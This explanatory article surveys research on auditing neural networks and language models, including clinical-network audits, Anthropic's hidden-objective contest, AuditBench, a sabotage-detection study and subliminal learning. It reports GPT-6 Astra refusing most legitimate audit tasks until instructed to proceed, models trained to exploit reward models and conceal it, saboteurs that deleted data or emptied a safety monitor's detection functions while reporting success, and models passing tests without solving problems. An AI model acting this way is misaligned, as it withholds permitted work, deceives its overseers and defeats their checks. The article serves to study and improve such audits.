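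Repairing the networks required access to their weights. Claude's edits removed all 16 flaws it had found, typically by changing 3 of a network's 433 parameters (its weights and constants), and 14 of the edits left every correct decision in the test set unchanged. Conventional retraining on correctly labeled requests also worked, but it changed nearly every parameter, so the result is harder for a physicist to check.

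Some of Claude's repairs gave networks weights of 100,000 or more, which are too large for the 16-bit arithmetic often used to run networks quickly. In that format, most of these networks sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist.

### What a calculator adds

Liu and Yang separated reading from calculation. They simulated 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain, each described by ten clinical factors and ten laboratory values with no medical meaning. The risk of death within a month depended on the clinical factors and, in some versions, on one relationship they planted in the laboratory values. In one version, each point above 6 in the third laboratory value added 0.9 to the log-odds of death. In another, the laboratory values raised the risk only if the fifth and eighth were both high.

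They trained networks on these patients and asked GPT-6 Astra to explain each network and write a surrogate model of it. A planted relationship counted as found if it appeared in the surrogate with the right sign and at least half the strength it had in the network.

| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator and weights | Calculator and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
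| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2,817 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | Not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | Not tested |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Astra interpreted the smallest of these networks well without tools. Rearranging a network's units and reversing some of their signs, without changing its predictions, made almost no difference to Astra's answers. But Astra could not do all the arithmetic for the network with 3,457 weights. In the runs that failed, it calculated how the prediction changed around one average patient and applied that rate to every patient. This method gives each laboratory value a separate effect, so it misses a risk that appears only when two values are both high.

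With the calculator, which let it run code on the network, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, including the 12 in which it could see only the network's predictions. The surrogates from those 12 runs were as accurate as the ones it made with the weights. Three other GPT-6 models read the networks about as accurately as Astra when they had the calculator and the weights.

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, October 2026) also suggests that calculation is the main difficulty. It describes a language model with 3 billion parameters trained to read networks with about 2,000 parameters. When the model had to predict the output of one block of a network in a single step, its accuracy plateaued at 45%, the same as a method that ignores the block's weights would achieve. When the model only had to multiply weights by inputs and ordinary code did the rest, its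 accuracy on new networks reached 99%.

Liu and Yang conclude that a vendor could allow this kind of audit without disclosing its weights. For networks like theirs, this supports Cen and Alur's case for starting with black-box access. But these networks have at most 20 inputs and fairly smooth outputs, so a program can explore them thoroughly. The study did not test whether predictions alone are enough to find a hidden trigger.

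### A biased label and a missing reference

Liu and Yang trained one network on biased outcome labels. They imagined a hospital that did not record some deaths because families took dying patients home. To imitate this, they lowered the recorded risk for female farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. The resulting network estimated this group's odds of death at about a fifth of the odds from a network trained on the correct labels.

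With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, including three in which it did not have the weights. It fitted an additive formula to the network's predictions for an invented population, then looked for groups whose predictions differed from the formula. A short script that tried combinations of factors found the group in under a second, although it placed the age boundary at 70. The script's designers already knew what form the bias took.

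This kind of search finds groups for which the network's prediction differs from the sum of their characteristics' separate effects, but it cannot show whether the labels are biased. If older women farmers really had survived more often, the network could look the same, just as two different histories can produce the same weight on asthma. If the hospital had missed deaths among all farmers equally, the additive formula would have given farming a lower weight, and no group would have stood out.

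Astra raised a related objection. Without tools, and with only the instruction "Answer the user's request", it declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a distortion, arguing, for example, that nobody can identify a distortion without a reference for what the group's risk should be. Liu and Yang accept that this is mathematically correct but say it does not answer their question. They added a paragraph telling Astra to choose the most defensible option wherever a task left something open, state its choice and continue. It then declined none of 24 tasks.

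The new paragraph stopped the refusals but did not supply the missing reference, so Astra had to choose one. An auditor who uses its answer needs to judge whether that choice was reasonable. An additive formula is not always a good reference. In some runs without tools, the researchers told Astra to use one. Five of those runs gave an answer for the network with correct labels, and all five raised a false alarm about patients with very low laboratory values. The alarm was false because the network was not additive for those patients even though its labels were unbiased.

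Repairing the biased network was harder than finding the group. In one version of the task, Astra had to raise the group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. The network's output cannot jump at age 65, so the log-odds of some patients near that age will be wrong by at least 0.8. Astra added 0.8 to every patient's log-odds, which minimized the largest error but left half the bias in place and created a new error for everyone else. Astra did much better with a calculator and a stated tolerance, though a script still did slightly better.

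### Accurate descriptions of accidental patterns

An accurate description of a network can still mislead readers about patients. Liu and Yang also gave Astra networks with no planted relationship. With the calculator, Astra listed between three and eight unexpected relationships in each run. These relationships were in the networks, and Astra reported their sizes correctly, but they were small accidents of training that a reader could easily mistake for medical findings.

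Comparing several networks does not necessarily reveal that an interaction is false. The researchers drew three new samples from the same simulated patients and trained a network on each. All three networks showed an interaction between the third and tenth laboratory values, with strengths of −0.55, −0.57 and −0.85, although the formula that generated the deaths contained no such interaction.

Agreement between the three networks does not by itself confirm the pattern, because the networks had the same design and their training cases came from the same patients, so they could share the same mistake. An auditor with the training cases could check whether the pattern was in the records, then test it on new patients to see whether it held more widely.

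### Filling gaps from memory

A language model may also describe what it expects to find. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably came from training on earlier experiments where people had done the same thing. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) looked for such reliance on memory by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude had no tools and no information about which images the classifiers had been trained on.

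Several of the networks classified pictures from CIFAR-10, a well-known collection with ten categories, four of vehicles and six of animals. Claude recognized the collection and correctly found that the outputs formed two groups. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one network. Claude still found the two groups, but it named their members in the usual CIFAR-10 order. It described the outputs for cars and trucks as deer and horses, and all nine category pairs it interpreted were wrong.

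Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude was 70% confident that the network classified photographs of animals. Claude correctly noticed that a feature related to green favored one of the outputs, but decided that this output meant "frog" when it meant trees.

Ahmed tested one language model, mostly with single runs, and following so many weights without a calculator may be unrealistic for any reader. The results are still a warning for medical audits. A language model has read a lot about what raises the risk of death, so if it reports that a network treats old age as dangerous, it may be repeating what it already knew. Liu and Yang guarded against this by planting relationships among meaningless laboratory values and checking every surrogate against the network's predictions.

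The radiotherapy study shows the same tendency. Language models reported 49 deviations across all its audits, and testing showed that four were false. In all four, the models named the jawbone rule, which Claude had also guessed when it had no weights to read.

### Why a clean verdict is harder

Claude was much less reliable with healthy networks. It examined five, including two from a pilot study, and cleared two without being forced to answer. For two others, the researchers demanded a verdict after the time limit. Claude cleared one but called its reading tentative, and reported a nonexistent flaw in the other. Its attempted repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth network. A safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of these networks, which may have worsened the results.

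Liu and Yang's results look better because Astra with the calculator raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. But those runs tested only whether Astra falsely reported a strong relationship in one of two particular places, and Astra did not have to show that the rest of the network was sound.

A claim that a network has a flaw is usually easy to check. If Claude reports that a network ignores cord limits that are up to 3 Gy too low, a physicist can submit a few requests with such limits and see whether it does. A claim that the network has no flaws is harder to check because it covers every possible request.

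Certifying that a network is correct also requires more reading than finding a shifted threshold, which a single unit can reveal, because correctness depends on all the units together. The smallest radiotherapy networks have 32 units that can each be on or off, which allows up to 4.3 billion combinations, each with its own formula for the score. Many combinations never occur in practice, but the auditor has to rule out or check each one to certify the network.

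Finding one flaw is also little evidence that an audit has found the others. Four of the pilot networks ignored the jawbone rule, and Claude found this in every one. But it missed a second flaw in all four, which nobody had planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, these networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time.

Testing cannot prove that a network is correct either, unless the auditor can try every input. One healthy network made no errors on 416,809 test requests, which gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1 in 139,000 for requests drawn in the same way. It could still have a narrower flaw, or one that affects a kind of request the tests rarely include.

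A smaller test can miss even a fairly wide trigger. If requests are spread evenly over the allowed range of target volumes and a fifth have a missing structure, about 1 in 400 will meet the hidden trigger's conditions. A random sample of 150 requests has a 31% chance of including at least one. Even if it does, that request may also break another rule, and the network may escalate it for that reason.

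Kabra and colleagues trained their language model specifically to find signs of hidden triggers. They trained it on networks with harmless oddities, then tested it on networks with triggers it had never seen. Its AUC was 0.93 on the standard kind of trigger and ranged from 0.74 to 0.89 in a mixed test with four kinds. The better of two hand-designed statistics also scored 0.93 on the standard kind, but it scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, on a fainter version.

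At the setting that caught 94% of the standard triggers, the language model also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 10 of 1,000 networks had such a trigger, it would flag about 9 of them and 198 clean ones, so fewer than 5% of its warnings would be correct. Hospitals had the same problem with false sepsis alerts. In the hardest case it missed, the trigger had barely changed the weights.

Reading a network from its weights also has mathematical limits. *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection* notes that no general method can efficiently find an input that makes a network produce a chosen output, although networks produced by ordinary training may not need one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a builder can hide behavior that no efficient inspection of the network will find.

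Formal verification can work better than a language model on a very small network. It either proves mathematically that the network follows a rule or finds a case in which it doesn't. Nusrat and Nusrat think it would probably outperform a language model on their networks, though they did not compare the two. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the network, and the procedure needs an exact statement of what the network should do, which nobody can write for a model that predicts which patients will die.

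## An auditing contest with and without training data

A large language model is harder to audit than the small clinical networks because nobody has a complete protocol or formula to check it against. In a study published in March 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a contest to test whether auditors could still work out why such a model behaved oddly. Three teams had the model's weights and a large sample of its training data, while a fourth could only ask it questions.

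### A model trained to please its scorer

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that learns from human ratings to score answers in place of a human judge. The reward model can make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot trained on its scores might learn to exploit them, even when users would dislike the result. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built a chatbot that exploits such mistakes.

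The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, and invented 52 biases for reward models. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Another language model wrote 522,670 documents set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these biases. The researchers trained Haiku on the documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first with sample answers and then with rewards, but never reinforced the other five.

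| How often the model exploited a bias when it could | 47 reinforced biases | 5 others |
|---|---|---|
| Original Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the sample answers | 33% | 34% |
| After the rewards | 37% | 45% |

The only thing the five biases share with the other 47 is that, according to the documents, reward models favor them all. The rise from 20% to 45% is therefore good evidence that the model had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models favor. The model also picked up new biases from news articles in a prompt, more so for biases of reward models than for those of other judges, such as mathematicians.

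At first the model often disclosed all this when asked. After the researchers trained it not to, the share of its replies that discussed the biases under hostile questioning fell from 39% to 3%. The model now had a hidden objective, which is an aim that a model pursues consistently and generally does not disclose when asked.

### Four teams

The auditors did not know what the researchers had done to the model. They first explored it freely. Then they had to explain why it oddly added an extra rhyme about the task to the end of a poem, and list other behaviors with the same cause. To answer correctly, they had to attribute the behaviors to the reward-model biases and name more than 90% of those biases.

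Three teams received the weights, about 70,000 sample conversations, 10,000 high-scoring answers, and 4.5 million text sequences described as pretraining data. About 450 of those sequences, or one in 10,000, came from the invented documents.

| Team | Access | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and data | 11 | 31 | Yes |
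| 3 | Weights (unused) and data, no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Questions only | 14+ | 70+ | No |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a language model's internal activity as a few active "features" from a very large set. Researchers work out what each feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

On Team 1, Jack Lindsey gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked through the features that the sentence activated. After almost 200, he found one that activated most strongly on the invented documents.

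Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. They found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a movie, and then examined similar features. One of these led them to 44 sample conversations in which the organizers had accidentally left tags for a private scratchpad. The team started the model's replies with one of these tags, which exposed more habits. When they put a list of the habits into a prompt, the eighth most active feature led them to the documents.

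Team 3 also used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of a reply for the model to finish. Their opening imitated a private note about what the model should remember not to mention. Among hundreds of completions, they noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study, which they planned to look up in the training data. Before they did, they searched for two names from one of the high-scoring answers. The search happened to find an invented document because the language model that wrote those documents often named people "Carlos Mendoza."

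Team 4 consisted of five researchers from outside Anthropic. They noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but they identified less than 15% of its habits and never found the cause.

### Did the training data decide it?

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) says access to training data "proved crucial," but also advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The failure of the team without data is weak evidence on its own, because if access had made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be that team.

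The teams' times are also hard to compare. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. Lindsey, who was in New York, found the documents at 10:49 a.m., before most of his teammates in California were awake, and the organizers then split the team. Team 1 was Lindsey and anyone who had seen his solution, so its time of 1.5 hours is that of the fastest member of the original, larger team.

Team 4 lacked the weights as well as the data, but lacking the weights probably doesn't explain its failure, because Team 3 succeeded without using them. The comparison between these two teams is the best evidence that the data mattered, although the teams also had different members.

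The contest was solvable in principle without the training data. In later tests, the model completed a prefilled reply like Team 3's, and 11% of the completions mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them. At that rate, 50 completions would almost certainly include at least one such mention. An auditor could then ask the model about the Oxford study and get it to describe the biases in detail.

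The difficulty was recognizing a clue. Even Team 3 overlooked brief mentions of the biases in some text the model produced from an empty prompt. An auditor with the data can check a hunch in seconds by searching for a phrase. Team 4 had to consider many other explanations, such as direct training to show each habit. The sample conversations would have ruled out many of these explanations, because they contained no examples of some habits.

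Access to the training data did not guarantee success. Before the contest, the researcher Fabien Roger tried a prototype with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 and failed to find the objective in nine hours.

On the other hand, these data were unusually helpful because they stated the secret outright. Marks and colleagues later tried semantic search, which ranks texts by how close their meaning is to a query. With Lindsey's sentence as the query, an invented document came 20th among the millions of sequences. This search didn't use the audited model. A real model might acquire an unwanted aim from thousands of examples that never mention it, and then there would be no such document to find.

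The sparse autoencoders were still useful for linking a habit to its source. Searching the training data with a chocolate-filled recipe returns other recipes, but when the model processes such a recipe, features related to reward-model biases become active. The researchers could change how likely the model was to add chocolate by adjusting these features.

Later attempts with AI auditors also suggest that the contest is difficult but not impossible without the training data. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes repeating the contest with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. Auditors with this tool and no training data won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with about 3% for other methods, according to Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026). Dubach notes that a keyword search of the training data finds the answer in seconds.

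But an AI auditor may not think of the right search. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier agent with data-analysis tools won 42% of the time. A summary of that work gives a win rate of only 13% under standard settings.

### Fifty-six models and no training data

A larger test left training data out of the comparison. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The behaviors included subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behavior in four ways, producing 56 models.

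The researchers planted a behavior by training some models on documents describing it, as in the contest, and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained every model not to confess. The milder method used only examples of good evasions, while the stricter one, KTO, also penalized confessions.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. It ended each audit with up to ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior.

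When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they reported a success rate of about 37% for plain chat. The revised paper gives 35.5%, along with these results:

| Additional tool | Success, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
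| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to weights. Each uses a helper model to write and run many varied prompts. Without the helper, the three techniques did no better than plain chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

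One of these tools, which makes a model write the user's messages, recovered some information about the training data. Some of the models gave Anthropic researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in plain chat because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the models wrote the user's messages, they produced users who said they were Anthropic researchers, like the users in their training conversations. With this tool, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

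The agent also missed clues, as Team 3 had. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming in these models, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The way a model was trained affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all configurations, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder secrecy training, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stricter kind. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The contest model was also trained on documents, so questioning might work less well on a model that learned its habits from examples.

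A failed search is more reassuring when the auditor is more likely to find a hidden behavior that exists. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behavior, and the auditor never accuses a clean model. If the auditor finds 87% of hidden behaviors, as the best tool did on the easiest models, then a failed search lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 1.5%. If the auditor finds only 22%, the chance falls to 8%. An auditor who has no information about the training can't tell which detection rate is closer to their own.

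The assumption about clean models is generous. Every AuditBench model had a planted behavior and the agent got ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often it would wrongly report a planted behavior in a clean model.

Auditing tools are also still improving. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviors in many models, then trained one small add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. The add-on works on models trained in quite different ways and has set a new record on AuditBench.

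### Three saboteurs caught by their behavior

Another Anthropic test did include clean models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left two benign. An automated agent put the models through about 2,100 test conversations, scored them and wrote reports. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

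He classified all five correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Some of the evidence was blatant. When the agent asked one saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, the saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists and reported the problem solved.

The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged individual conversations with the other two, but these were hard to notice among thousands of others. For example, if 20 of 2,000 conversations scored 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average would rise by only 0.08. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

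So an auditor can sometimes identify a dangerous model from its behavior alone. But this was an easy case, because the researchers had not trained the models to hide their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that it would be much harder to catch a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or one that behaved well whenever it detected a test.

### Data that look harmless

The pneumonia researchers had every training case and still needed doctors to explain the asthma rule. An auditor of a language model might read all the training data and not even notice that anything needs explaining.

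One of the saboteurs may be an example. An instructed copy of the model had written its training examples, with orders to mention its goal only in a private scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the scratchpads before training. Yet when someone gave the finished saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this might be subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to it. (Some of the examples did contain obvious sabotage, so there are other possible explanations.)

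Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026, according to Hughes's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual setup. Researchers give a "teacher" model instructions saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply containing anything other than three-digit numbers and separators, and train a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student is a copy of the same original model without the instructions. When asked for its favorite animal, it names cats much more often than before training.

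A toy model shows how this can happen. It has one weight, w, and its two outputs are a number equal to 2w and a liking for cats equal to 3w. A teacher and a student both start with w = 1, so their outputs are 2 and 3. Someone raises the teacher's w to 1.5 to increase its liking for cats, which changes its outputs to 3 and 4.5. The student then trains only on the teacher's number, 3. It can match that number only by raising its own w to 1.5, which also raises its liking for cats to 4.5. If the two outputs depended on separate weights, copying the number would not affect the student's liking for cats.

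Real networks have many weights, but most of them affect many outputs. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes an example from Cloud and colleagues. A small network learns to recognize handwritten digits and also has some spare outputs with no assigned purpose. A student network with the same starting weights as the first trains only to copy the spare outputs, on images of random noise. The student can then recognize digits much better than chance, although it never saw one in training.

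Filtering the data more strictly doesn't necessarily help. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested students on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, written by a teacher that liked a particular animal. It reports that a preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when its content contradicted the preference.

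Madl removed a name from what the student learned to copy. The student's probability of producing that name still rose to 40% on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level, because related words conveyed the preference. An auditor could detect this after training by looking for words with an unusual rise in probability. But when the trait was a tendency to agree with users' false statements, about 63% of the teacher's effect reached the student, and Madl tried four audits without detecting the trait.

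It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues found that the animal preferences appeared in open models only when the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standard instructions that had accompanied the training examples. At the best setting, one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with those instructions, up from 9% before training, but in only 13% without them.

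Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile. That seems right for animal preferences in these models. But the digit network did not use LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose.

Auditors can sometimes find traits in a model's weights that they can't see in its training data. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) have one teacher generate datasets for several different tasks and train a separate student on each. They measure how each student's weights changed from the original model. A trait that the teacher passes on regardless of the task should change the weights by about the same amount every time, while the changes due to skills should vary.

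Suppose the change associated with a trait is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three students, and the change associated with a skill is 2, 5 and 8. The skill's average is five times as large, but dividing each average by the variance of its three values gives 150 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill, so the trait ranks higher.

Egan and colleagues used a version of this calculation to recover animal preferences without knowing in advance what to look for. The method always returns some pattern of weight changes, even when there is no hidden trait. To find out what the pattern does, an auditor has to exaggerate it and see how the model's answers change. The auditor also needs the original model and several students of the same teacher, which an outsider with one finished model would not have.

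The paraphrase study suggests recording where training data came from and testing the model that wrote it. For someone auditing the student, the important facts are which model produced the number lists and whether that model and the student started from the same weights, but the lists contain neither fact.

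## Recovering or certifying facts about hidden training cases

An auditor who can't see the training cases can try to recover information about them from the model. How much the auditor can recover usually depends on whether an earlier version of the model still exists. The model's builder can also prove particular facts about the data without showing it to anyone.

The training cases cannot be recovered from a formula as small as the endocarditis score, because very different sets of patients can produce the same three weights. Large networks can hold far more traces of their training data. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, while the data from a round of further training may take up less than one gigabyte.

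### Texts that would have moved the weights the same way

Developers often release a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning (further training) but keep the fine-tuning data secret. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the two versions to search a public collection for texts that could have produced the change in weights.

The SELECT method first has the fine-tuned model label every text in the collection, because training requires an answer as well as a text. It then calculates how training on each text would change the weights, and subtracts the old weights from the new ones to find how the real training changed them. SELECT adds texts to its selection one at a time, so that their combined effect on the weights is as close as possible in direction to the real change.

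The combined effect of the articles matters, as an invented example with two weights shows. Suppose fine-tuning raised the first weight by 3 and the second by 2. Each sports article in the collection would raise the weights by 1.0 and 0.2, and each business article by 0.2 and 1.0. A single sports article matches the change better than a single business article. But three sports articles would raise the weights by 3.0 and 0.6, which is far too little for the second weight. Two sports articles and one business article would raise them by 2.2 and 1.4, which is nearly the same 3-to-2 ratio as the actual change.

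A text's effect on the model's weights also changes during training. Outsiders don't have the weights from the middle of the run, so SELECT approximates them by averaging the starting and final weights in different proportions, then repeats the calculation for each average.

To test the method, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on 10,000 labeled texts for each of three tasks. SELECT then chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the researchers trained another copy of the original GPT-2 on them.

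| Task | Accuracy with random passages | With selected passages | With the true data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55% | 64% | 81% |

Choosing the passages with the best individual fit gave only 48% on the news task, which is worse than choosing at random.

### What a stand-in can answer

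On the news task, the selected passages closed nearly two-thirds of the accuracy gap between random passages and the true data, but they resembled the true articles only slightly more than the random passages did. The distance in meaning from the true articles was 1.11 for the random passages and 1.07 for the selected ones. In a separate check, real training texts scored 0.685 on this measure.

The selection therefore teaches a model roughly the same skill as the hidden cases. An auditor could use it to learn what kind of task the fine-tuning was for, or to build a working imitation of the model. But the selection is not a sample of the hidden cases, so an auditor could not count its business articles to find out how many the builder used.

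It also can't show whether the outcome labels were fair, because the labels come from the model under audit. If an auditor applied this method to a pneumonia network, the asthma patients it selected would be labeled with the network's own low risk estimates. The auditor would find that asthma patients seldom died, but would learn nothing about the role of intensive care.

The result also depends heavily on the public collection. In another test of the news task, Morris and colleagues reached 79% when SELECT searched Wikipedia passages but 36% when it searched film reviews. When they added the true training texts to the collection, results improved as the share of those texts grew, which suggests that the method can locate them. An auditor who suspects that a builder used a particular public dataset could therefore get some useful evidence by including it in the collection.

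### Comparing two versions of a model

An auditor who only wants to know what the fine-tuning was about can compare the model before and after it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on the opening words of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in their internal activity. This difference reflected the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", and amplifying it made the model write recipes in response to unrelated requests.

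The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which could also ask each version five questions. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 30 of 33 models (91%). An agent without the comparison managed 39%, even with 50 questions. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, through the subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues discovered. The agent identified this preference from the comparison alone, although no one could have found it by reading the numbers.

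Specific facts are sometimes recoverable as well. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, start both versions on a nearly empty prompt, such as "The", and choose each next word by a score that exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning:

score = 2 × log(probability after fine-tuning) − log(probability before)

If the original and fine-tuned models both give "the" a probability of 10%, but fine-tuning has raised "cake" from 0.1% to 1%, ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model would produce "the" ten times as often as "cake". The formula weights each word by the square of its new probability divided by its old one. This gives 0.1 for both words, so they become equally likely. The method recovered planted details, such as drug names and vote counts, word for word in 16 of 20 tests.

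Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use the same kind of output scores but generate no text. They count which words fine-tuning makes more likely across ordinary web pages. They tried this on an open copy of the model from Anthropic's auditing contest, in which the team without training data had failed to uncover the model's 52 planted biases. The words they found related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate" would be an excellent clue for an auditor. "Math" also counts as a match, for a bias toward reassuring users that math can be difficult, but it is hard to see how an auditor would infer that bias from the word.

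### Why these successes may not carry over

Most of these models had learned from many documents about one subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents generally failed to identify even the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers a wide range of subjects, left little or no trace. Kocher and colleagues did better at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data, but commercial training is far more varied than those mixtures.

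The form of the training data also matters. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a method that keeps only the strongest component of the change in each block of weights, to try to preserve a planted behavior while removing the training that hides it. The post reports success rates of 85% to 98% on AuditBench models trained on documents describing the behavior, but only 18% to 38% on those trained on conversations demonstrating it. On the contest model, keeping one component revealed none of the 52 biases and keeping three components revealed three biases, though the agent had only ten guesses.

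A builder who wants to hide something can also train the model to evade these methods. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several of them on models with hidden triggers. The best method ranked a telling word among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But some changes to the models defeated the methods that compare weights, other changes defeated those that compare behavior, and no method withstood both kinds.

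They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method that had seemed to find triggers ranked them just as highly in the controls. It was detecting prompts the model had been trained on, whether or not the trained response was harmful. Ahmed found a related problem when Claude read image classifiers. After he scrambled one network's weights, Claude still named the correct dataset as its best guess, with 45% confidence. A correct answer about hidden data is weak evidence unless the auditor has checked that the same method gives a different answer when it should.

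### When no earlier version is available

All of these comparisons require an earlier version of the model, but not necessarily the one from just before the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues got similar results with an even earlier version, from before the model's chat training. But a model trained from scratch has no useful earlier version, because its starting weights were random and the difference from them includes everything it learned. Most networks that hospitals and welfare offices fit to their own records would be trained this way.

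If the earlier version existed but is missing, an auditor may be able to reconstruct it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) uses several models separately fine-tuned from the same original with LoRA, the add-on method. Each model's weights are the original weights plus a change of a simple mathematical form, so the auditor can search for one set of original weights that fits all the models. A secret in-house system is unlikely to have enough related models for this method.

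An auditor can also use a substitute for the earlier version. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* contrasts a fine-tuned model's output scores with those of a reference given safety instructions, and reports that this also exposes planted behavior. This contrast is less specific because it shows how the model departs from cautious behavior rather than how training changed it.

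### Was this case used, and how common was this trait?

Some audit questions are narrower, such as whether a company trained a model on a particular patient's file. Membership inference tests for this by checking how well the model predicts the case, since models usually predict their training cases better than new ones. But some cases are easy for any model to predict, so a stronger test called LiRA compares the real model with many imitation models, some trained with the case and some without, to see which group it resembles.

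LiRA can require hundreds of these imitations, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). To train them, the auditor needs data similar to the hidden cases. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested LiRA on language models with up to a billion weights in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). In practical settings, the AUC stayed below 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The task is easier for an auditor who has the earlier version of a fine-tuned model, and tests such as *JUMP* (2026) have separate forms for auditors with and without that version.

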